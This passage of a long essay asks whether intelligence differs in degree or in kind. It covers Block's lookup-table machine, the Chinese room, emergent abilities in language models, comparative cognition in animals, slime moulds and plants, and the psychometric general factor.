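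Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. An imaginary married hermit would likewise refute a definition of "bachelor" as "man who lives alone". This is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from the argument about real machines. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Its lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a table that fits into *N* bits can cover only about log₂ *N* bits of conversation. Shieber put the information capacity of the universe at 10¹²⁰ bits and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, which allows about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per character, so that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. No physically possible table could keep up a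 sensible conversation for longer, whatever the judge chose to say.

An LLM that can converse sensibly about almost anything for an hour is therefore not a lookup table, but it may still use some other process that falls short of intelligence. Block's argument leaves this open, because he describes a process that is too simple and doesn't say what would be enough. He thinks his lookup-table machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could say more.

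McDermott also questions premise 2. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind that we were willing to call intelligent. Software could in principle convert it automatically into a table by working out every reply in advance, much as programmers speed up a slow program by storing its results. McDermott sees no reason to stop calling it intelligent after the conversion. Many people will find this hard to accept, since looking up a reply seems so different from thinking of one. But if he is right, premise 2 seems plausible because we notice the trivial program that searches the table and forget the table itself, which contains the results of an enormous amount of computation.

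Lookup and thought may not be cleanly separate. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep", an exhaustive table needs a different set of branches than it would for any other name. A programmer could merge all these branches by adding a place to store the name. McDermott rules this out because the result would no longer be the table Block described. But a programmer who kept adding such devices, for grammar, topics and inference, would gradually turn the table into a real language-processing program, and it would be difficult to say which addition made it intelligent. Block requires only "at least a minimal degree" of richness, which sounds more like a point on a scale than a difference in kind.

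Block also thinks that intelligent things can work in different ways. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows one thing that intelligence is not, and there may be no single process that all intelligent things share.

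### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle reasoned that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese. The rules can be as complex as we like, so the argument would cover LLMs as well as lookup tables.

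The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he would be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Block, who used a similar example, thinks that some systems of this kind would be intelligent and others not, depending on whether their internal states cause one another as our mental states do. Searle thinks that a system with those causal relations would still be a simulation. Both accept that the room's answers are perfect, so its behaviour can't settle the disagreement. If Searle is right, there is a real divide between systems that understand and systems that don't, but we could still rank systems by how well they solve problems.

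### Seven features of a process

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, try to say what an intelligent process contains. They hold that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising. A finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity, and developers train AI systems mostly on traces. Richardson and colleagues list seven features to look for in any "solver", whether a person, an animal group or a machine:

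- generative trial and revision: making many attempts and refining them through failure;
- temporal extension: returning to the same material on different occasions and building on earlier attempts;
- engagement with uncertainty: tolerating not knowing, and noticing when a problem is badly specified;
- feedback with the medium: changing course when the material, such as a proof or a dataset, resists;
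- value-laden framing: deciding which problems and which moves are worth pursuing;
- social and dialogical accountability: answering to other people, who may challenge the solver's reasoning or its view of the problem;
- formative dimension: changing as a practitioner through the work, largely in ways that are hard to put into words.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish three grades of likeness between two systems. Systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, as Block's machine and Aunt Bertha do. They are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share the seven features, though each may realise them differently. Hard equivalence requires them to run the same step-by-step procedure using the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think this is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer, and it would also exclude Block's Martians.

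Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, shows why the grades matter. It predicts people's choices in new experiments better than models designed for the purpose. But it often still predicts people's usual choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. Centaur is a more useful example than the lookup table because it exists and its different process eventually showed up in its behaviour.

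Richardson and colleagues assessed nine kinds of AI system, from 2022 prompting methods to 2026 coding agents and automated scientists. For each feature, they judged whether the system carries it out, only displays it, or does neither. None carries out more than two features: trial and revision, and feedback with the medium. In their view, an agent that saves notes and reads them in a later session only displays temporal extension, because the notes hold what it learned and the agent itself has not changed. None of the systems decides which problem is worth solving, and even the automated scientists rank hypotheses within an objective that a person gave them.

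Some of these requirements seem too strict. A student in an examination also works on problems that someone else chose, and we don't think her less intelligent for it. People rely on notebooks too, although they usually remember something without them. It is unclear why being answerable to others should be part of intelligence itself, when it might just be one of the ways people acquire it.

The proposal makes process largely a matter of degree. Two systems are strongly equivalent "to the extent that" they share the features, and a system can have two of the seven, or five. A system can also have some features only in part. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, carry out trial and revision on problems hard enough to need the steps, but only display it on easier ones. Carrying out a feature and only displaying it may still differ in kind, but that would create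 seven small divides rather than one large one. Richardson and colleagues also find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms and slime moulds, so their criterion doesn't apply only to people.

The proposed way to measure these features is a "process audit". An auditor might pose a question that has no single answer and see whether the solver notices, or dispute a correct answer halfway through and see whether the solver defends it or gives in. This is a better test than checking final answers, but it is still a test of behaviour. Block's programmers could add hesitations, crossings-out and well-judged replies to objections to their table, and it would pass the audit too. The best answer to this worry is Shieber's calculation that no such table could exist. A varied audit that a real system could not have prepared for would be good evidence about its process, though not proof.

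### Narrow and general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell's 2021 article *Why AI is harder than we think* disputes the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. In a lecture with the same title, Mitchell (2022) called this assumption the first of four fallacies and traced the criticism to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who named it the first-step fallacy.

Mitchell's argument is compatible with intelligence having degrees. It depends only on the premise that the methods behind a narrow success may not extend to general intelligence, however far researchers push them. Distance from the moon also comes in degrees, and the monkey that climbs a tree reduces it by a few metres, but the monkey can't reach the moon by climbing.

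This warning applies to graded accounts too. Placing chess programs, chatbots and people on one scale doesn't show that whatever moved a system up the last few points will also move it up the next few. Deep Blue played better chess than any previous program because it searched enormous numbers of positions very quickly, but today's LLMs did not come from making that search faster.

The warning has to be applied case by case, since it has proved less accurate for some systems than for others. A forum summary of her article, also called *Why AI is harder than we think*, gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of an advance that was not a first step towards AGI. Developers have since kept the same broad approach and added more data, computing power and further training. The resulting systems write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.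 GPT-3 was clearly a step towards these systems, whatever differences remain between them and people.

### Sudden jumps

If AI systems changed abruptly as they grew, as water does when it boils, that might be evidence of a real divide. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported what looked like changes of this kind. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The argument for a divide would then be:

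1. Some abilities are absent in models below a certain size and appear suddenly above it.
2. A sudden appearance of this kind marks a change in how the model works, and not just an improvement.
3. So larger models differ in kind from smaller ones.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attacked premise 1. They argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose that an answer takes 30 steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. If only a perfect answer earns a mark, the chance of earning it is *p*³⁰:

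| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right, out of 30 | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

A researcher who gave credit for each correct step would see steady improvement down the table, while one who marked only perfect answers from the same models would see almost none until per-step accuracy reached 0.90, and then a leap from 4% to 74% at 0.99. The leap matters in practice because a calculation with one wrong step may be useless, but it could happen without anything new developing inside the model.

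Later work found that scoring explains some jumps but not others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, which differed only in size and random starting point, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add these numbers and a group that could not, with few in between. The scoring had not created this split, because it remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error.

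They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They reset part of the model in 80 different random ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up one-tenth of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times as large scored around that level or better.

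These results partly support both camps. Each model either had the skill or did not, as believers in emergence would expect. But once models were large enough to learn the skill, the proportion that learned it rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump that was partly due to luck.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia model and checked when each run learned simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. That skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes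 did.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. To test whether the patterns were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two versions, which is good evidence of a real internal change and supports premise 2 for these skills.

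Other researchers have tried to defend emergence by measuring it against something other than model size. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains, Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in models that predict text less well and present in models that predict it better. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models that predicted text equally well and differed greatly in what they could do, so this measure doesn't always show where the jump happens either. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some authors call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, as with legal reasoning. This use of the word doesn't imply a jump, since such an ability can still grow gradually.

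The jumps that survive are in particular skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that performance on individual tasks can change abruptly while a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly. We would expect this if a model acquires many skills, each at a different time. These jumps would support a divide between intelligent and unintelligent systems only if one of them made a system intelligent. The skills that Baherwani and colleagues traced, such as continuing a repeated sequence, are far too modest for that, and two models of the same size can differ in whether they have them.

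## Intelligence in animals, plants and cells

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals was "certainly one of degree and not of kind". But he also called the difference enormous, in a passage that the psychologist Derek Penn quotes in *why are we so odd?!* (2011), and thought it would remain immense even if people had civilised an ape as thoroughly as they have the dog.

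Darwin relied heavily on anecdotes about clever animals, but later experiments have provided evidence for his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that western scrub jays hide food in many places and avoid going back for worms that have had time to rot. Gardner and colleagues report that crows and their relatives can solve puzzles with up to eight steps, and that bees count landmarks on the way to food.

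### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that there is a real break between human and animal minds despite this evidence. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but think only people reason about relations between relations. For example, even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest and a doghouse look nothing alike.

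The usual test for animals is a matching task. An animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another pair of identical objects, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees the mixed pair EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more objects in each display. These animals seem to be matching one relation to another.

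Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by judging how varied each display is. Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on variety:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the proportion of icons in the display that are of type *i*. If all the icons are the same, *H* is 0, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, while two have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find "different" harder to recognise in a small display, but "same" just as easy. Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in two baboons in 2001. When the researchers reduced the sample from 16 icons to two, the baboons did as well as before on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones. The change made hardly any difference to two people who took the same test.

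Animals also seem to have trouble applying the idea of sameness to a new task. In another experiment, baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort food from other things. They then had to treat two foods as "the same" because both were food. On average, they needed 14,576 more trials to get 80% of new pairs right.

The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981 researchers reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and can opener. Nobody has repeated that result. When other researchers retested her with geometric shapes, they found that she was counting how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

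The results of a study of eight hooded crows are harder to explain by reward tracking alone. The crows learned to choose the earlier of two neighbouring cards in a series from A to E. The researchers then rewarded them many more times for choosing D over E, which should have made D more attractive than B if the birds were only tracking rewards. But crows that had seen a circle under each card, shrinking from A to E, still preferred B to D, while crows that had seen circles of equal size did not. Penn and colleagues accept that the first group may have had some mental picture of the order, but deny that this amounts to logical inference.

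Darwin's defenders can also point to other experiments on bees and crows. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction* cites evidence that bees did better than chance at telling same from different with objects they had never seen. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows trained only to match identical items then matched relations without further training. The crows could still have found the right answers by judging how varied the items were, so this result doesn't refute Penn and colleagues. But it makes it less likely that animals succeed only after thousands of rewarded trials.

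Other researchers accepted that there is a gap but questioned its cause. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributed the apparent break to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether the gap comes from external symbol systems, such as writing and numerals, rather than from the brain. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the early experiences that children have.

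Penn and colleagues are closer to Darwin than their title, "Darwin's mistake", suggests. They describe the discontinuity between human and animal minds as one "in the degree" to which a mind can work like a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and they accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. If Neanderthals and earlier humans were still alive, we might find a series of intermediate abilities. The wide gap between living species would then exist because the species in between died out, and it wouldn't show that intelligence has a natural boundary.

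### The ladder of species

Even if species differ in degree, it misrepresents evolution to arrange them on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then rats, cats and monkeys, and people at the top. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for doing this. The ladder comes from an ancient idea called the *scala naturae*, or scale of nature, whereas evolution branches like a tree. Rats and monkeys descend from a common ancestor that was neither, and both have been evolving ever since. Comparing living rats, cats and monkeys therefore can't show the stages through which human intelligence developed.

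Distantly related species can also have similar abilities, so a species' place on the evolutionary tree doesn't tell us what it can do. The ancestors of cuttlefish separated from those of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago, but cuttlefish, like scrub jays, seem to remember what they ate, where and when.

We can rank animals by weight even though they evolved on separate branches, so the evolutionary tree doesn't by itself rule out ranking them by intelligence. To show that such a ranking fails, researchers have to show that different abilities don't rise and fall together across species.

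*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tasks took each participant three to five hours. Ten were about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The other six were about the social world, such as learning from a demonstration and understanding what someone was trying to do.

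Herrmann and colleagues compared two explanations of human cognition. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same amount on both kinds of task. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from others, the children should have been well ahead only on the social tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses, including results for some individual tasks.

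| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Tracking a reward after it moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward after locations change | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
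| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Understanding a failed intention | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the children were better at using noise to find rewards and the chimpanzees were much better with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Which group was more intelligent overall depends on how much each task counts, as with the invented systems Alder and Birch. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, add that a later analysis of the scores found no general factor, meaning no single statistical factor behind performance on all the tasks.

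The averages are only a rough guide. Participants had a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of guessing correctly on some tasks but could not succeed by guessing on others, and the stick task had only one trial. The testers were also human, which might have helped the children on social tasks. Tomasello and Moll reply that in earlier studies of many of the same tasks, it made no difference whether apes interacted with people or with other apes. The children were, if anything, shyer than the apes.

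A more serious doubt concerns the explanation, because the children also beat the apes at physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Penn and colleagues proposed something similar, but Tomasello and Moll doubt that a talent for analogy could explain the children's social scores, let alone language and institutions.

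Adults would easily outdo both apes on most of these tasks. Herrmann and colleagues think this is largely because children use their social skills to learn what other people know. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. But in one laboratory task, chimpanzees remembered numbers on a screen better than people did, although people later caught up with practice.

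### Comparing mistakes

High scores don't show how an animal or machine solves a problem. The baboons passed the matching test, and only their pattern of mistakes suggested that they were judging variety. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) want researchers to look for such patterns routinely. They call the ordinary method, which tests whether an animal can solve a problem, "success testing". In "signature testing", researchers also examine errors, biases and limits, because different processes could produce the same success but are less likely to produce the same mistakes.

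Different mistakes suggest that two species reach the same score in different ways, as with the baboons and people, while similar mistakes suggest that they share a process. For example, *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) reports that pigeons have some of the same biases as people. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* compares pigeons with primates on tasks involving numbers and strings of letters. Primates did consistently better, but the same variables affected both groups' behaviour, so the difference seemed to be one of degree.

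Many comparisons between people and AI systems still judge them by their success at tasks. The Animal-AI Testbed adapts experiments from animal research for artificial agents in a virtual world. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared AI systems with children aged six to ten. The AI systems did about as well as the children at simple navigation, but worse when they had to take a detour or keep track of an object that had gone out of sight. Explaining why they did worse would require further tests.

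Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven language models tasks that psychologists use to study human reasoning. Like people, the models often answered irrationally, but their wrong answers were often not the ones people tend to give. They also sometimes gave different answers to the same task. This suggests that the models were not reasoning as people do, although the finding applies only to models from early 2024.

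Mistakes that resemble human ones are weaker evidence of human-like processing in a language model than in a pigeon. Pigeons don't learn from human writing, so a pigeon that shares a human bias probably processes information in a similar way or faces a similar problem. A language model has learned from billions of sentences by people who make these mistakes, so it might reproduce the mistakes without sharing the process that causes them in people. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models on new tasks that people have not written about.

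### An idealised human standard

Comparisons between humans and animals can also go wrong when people overrate themselves. In the 1890s, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. He meant this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, to guard against sentimental stories about animals, and it doesn't stop people from overrating human abilities.

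Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, calls that second mistake "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what people typically do. For example, someone might deny that a crow plans because its behaviour depends on simple cues, without checking how much human planning depends on them too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same complaint about how neural networks are judged, noting that critics are very sceptical of the machine's performance but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance used for comparison.

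Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of underrating language models. The first is to treat every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else may have caused it. For example, a 2022 study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen.

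Explanations of this kind can become excuses. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" These puzzles require applying the relation between one pair of strings to another pair, the kind of reasoning that Penn and colleagues found only in people. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool such as a programming language.

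Neither side of that argument should be accepted without a test. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can count reliably should solve the scrambled puzzles. If it still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure. Lampinen's experiment is convincing for the same reason. He removed the suspected obstacle, and the models improved.

The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. They argue that a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if people use a different method, because the model's method works for new numbers. A model that had only memorised a large table of sums couldn't add in this sense. They judge ability by how general and flexible the method is, and generality and flexibility come in degrees.

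Even if people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, Millière and Rathkopf don't think that every feature of human thinking is a requirement. They agree that research has to start with human thinking, but they leave it to experiments to find out which abilities a model has. Human thinking also influences how researchers test animals. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* points out that people design the tests for complex thinking, usually by adapting tasks for human adults or children, which favours participants who have language.

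### Slime moulds and plants

Without a human standard, the limits of intelligence are less obvious. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres and has no nervous system. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small maze, then put food at two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a thick tube along the shortest path between the two points.

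A slime mould can find a short route through a maze without a map. Fluid flows back and forth through its network of tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and then carry even more, while those that carry less shrink and disappear. A short route offers less resistance than a long one, so its tubes tend to remain. Slime moulds can also change with experience. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds reach food by crossing a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which are bitter but harmless in small amounts. The slime moulds hesitated at first but crossed faster over the following days. After two days without the substance, they hesitated again.

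Gardner and colleagues, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, say that slime moulds may have "unminded" intelligence, meaning that they solve problems that matter to their survival without having a mind or consciousness. This description fits the experiments, but someone who thinks intelligence requires a mind would say that slime moulds only behave as if they were intelligent. This disagreement is about what "intelligence" means, since both sides accept that slime moulds find short paths and that flowing fluid explains how.

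Some of the facts in the dispute over plants are also uncertain. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2014 that *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed, stopped folding them after being dropped repeatedly without harm, and still ignored the drops a month later. In 2016 they reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light. The seedlings grew in Y-shaped mazes where the fan came on before the light, and when only the fan came on later, most of them grew toward where the light would have been. Kasey Markel repeated the pea experiment in 2020 with more plants, judging the results without knowing how each plant had been trained, and found no sign of learning.

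The two experiments test for different kinds of learning. Learning to ignore a harmless disturbance is one of the simplest kinds, and slime moulds seem to do it too. Learning that one event predicts another would put plants much closer to animals, but the evidence that plants can do this is weak. Some critics, such as Lincoln Taiz and colleagues in 2019, have focused on the claim that plants are conscious, arguing that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. Even if these critics are right, plants could solve problems without awareness.

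### Grading systems by the size of their goals

The biologist Michael Levin thinks people should ask how much intelligence each system has, and of what kind, rather than where intelligence begins. In 2019 he proposed comparing systems by the size of the largest goals they can pursue, in both space and time. He calls this range a "cognitive light cone", after the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. It depends on how large and distant a system's goals are, not on how far the system can see or reach.

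A bacterium swims towards food by comparing the concentration of chemicals around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, so its goals cover a tiny area and a short time. A dog may care about what happens in its neighbourhood today, but it can't work towards something in another city next month. People can try to prevent a war on another continent, or plant trees for their great-grandchildren.

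Levin also applies the scale to groups of cells. When a salamander loses a leg, the remaining cells grow a new one and stop when it is complete. He argues that the cells together have the goal of making a leg, although no single cell does. He and his colleagues also produced tadpoles with eyes and other organs in the wrong places. Many still became largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they belonged. Levin considers reaching the same end by a new route a sign of intelligence, even if the cells involved have no brain. This suggests that researchers could find a system's goals by disturbing it and seeing what it restores.

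Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, apply Levin's general approach to AI. They consider "is it intelligent?" too imprecise a question to start from, and would instead give each AI system a profile recording, for example, whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can talk it into a falsehood, and how much its behaviour changes over time. Two chatbots with the same benchmark score could have very different profiles.

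The obvious objection to Levin, and to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's broad definition, is that if cells and thermostats count as intelligent, calling something intelligent gives us hardly any information about it. A thermostat does have a goal in Levin's sense, since it works to keep a room at a set temperature, but whether this makes it an agent depends on what else agency requires.

Levin can reply that his scale is informative because systems differ in how much intelligence they have. Every object has a temperature, but thermometers are still useful because a cup of tea and the surface of the Sun have very different readings. Similarly, a thermostat and a person can both be on his scale and still be very far apart. This is a good answer to the objection as it stands. But it means that calling something "intelligent" conveys little by itself, and that the value of Levin's account depends on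 whether the scale measures the right thing.

Goal size alone doesn't seem to measure intelligence. The automatic controls that keep a national electricity grid at a steady frequency have a goal that covers a whole country, but they are much simpler than a crow. Levin can answer that the controls have few ways of reaching their goal and can't find new ones. That is true, but it means flexibility has to count as well as size. Goal size also doesn't give a single ranking, because one system's goal can be larger in space while another's is larger in time. The grid controls cover hundreds of kilometres and respond within seconds, while an oak adjusts its growth to light and damage over a few metres for centuries.

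## The general factor in people and in AI models

The best evidence for a single scale of intelligence comes from mental tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared preparatory-school boys' marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Boys who did well at one tended to do well at the others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement. Spearman's correlations ranged from 0.40, between music and pitch, to 0.83, between classics and French.

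Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many cultures and with very different tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman thought that each test measured a skill specific to that test and a general ability common to all of them, which he called *g* and compared to mental energy. Psychologists now also use *g*, or "the general factor", to mean the statistical pattern, and they disagree about whether a single ability causes it.

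### What factor analysis does

Suppose that a large group of people take three tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotating shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how much scores differ from person to person). The total variance is then 3. Next, the researcher looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between people, choosing weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Since the tests all correlate equally, they get equal weights, and the component has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. It therefore accounts for two thirds of the total. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the formula is:

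share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Three uncorrelated tests would still give a first component that explains a third of the variance, so these percentages mean little unless we know how many tests there were.

Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variance that the tests share, and treats the rest as specific to each test. If a single factor explains all the correlations between tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their correlations with the factor. In the example, the tests correlate at 0.5, so each must correlate with the factor at about 0.71 (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). The factor then explains half of the variance in each test, which is less than the two thirds that the component captured. Studies of AI models use both methods, so their percentages are not always comparable. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%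 of the variance in test scores.

The general factor, *g*, is useful for prediction. Someone's score on one test is a reasonable guide to their score on another, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that *g* also predicts education, health and performance at work. The general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so psychologists can rank people by overall performance and get almost the same ranking from different sets. That ranking is a real single scale, at least for people who take tests of this kind, but it doesn't follow that people who rank higher have more of a single underlying property.

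### The same table without a single ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate in this way even if no general ability exists. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 independent elements, so that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will then have about 250 elements in common. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is:

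elements in common / elements in each test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

Three tests of this kind produce the table above, and the first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance. Thomson's model also explains why different sets of tests rank people so similarly. A large set draws on nearly all of the elements, so two large sets add up nearly the same elements. In this model, a person's position on the general factor would still be informative, but as a total of many separate strengths.

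Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. On their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child who reads well meets more new words, for example, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow an argument. In a simple version with three abilities, the first eventually reaches this level:

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m*(*x*₂ + *x*₃)

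Here *K*₁ is the level the first ability would have reached alone, and *m* is how much it gains from each of the other two, which follow the same rule. If the three *K*s are unrelated and vary equally between people, and *m* is 0.2, the abilities will correlate at exactly 0.5.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They think each test uses some processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and others that many tests need, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. A weakness in one of these shared processes can limit performance on many tests, whatever the person's other strengths. This would explain why difficult reasoning puzzles, which depend most heavily on the shared processes, tend to correlate most strongly with other tests.

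Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the pattern in the scores, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes the pattern. According to Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap theory, the pattern exists but no single capacity causes it. Correlations measured on one occasion can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict the same correlations. Repeated measurements are more helpful. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with better vocabularies made faster gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made faster gains in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, but it could happen even if people also had a general ability.

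### Primary abilities and multiple intelligences

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, gave 56 tests to 240 students and concluded in 1938 that they measured seven "primary" abilities, including verbal comprehension, memory, and skill with numbers and space. He could reach a different conclusion from Spearman's with similar data because researchers can describe the same correlations with one large factor and several small ones, or with several factors of similar size, just as we can give a ship's position in miles north and east or as a distance and a bearing. But Thurstone's primary abilities also correlated with one another, so a general factor could be found in the correlations among them.

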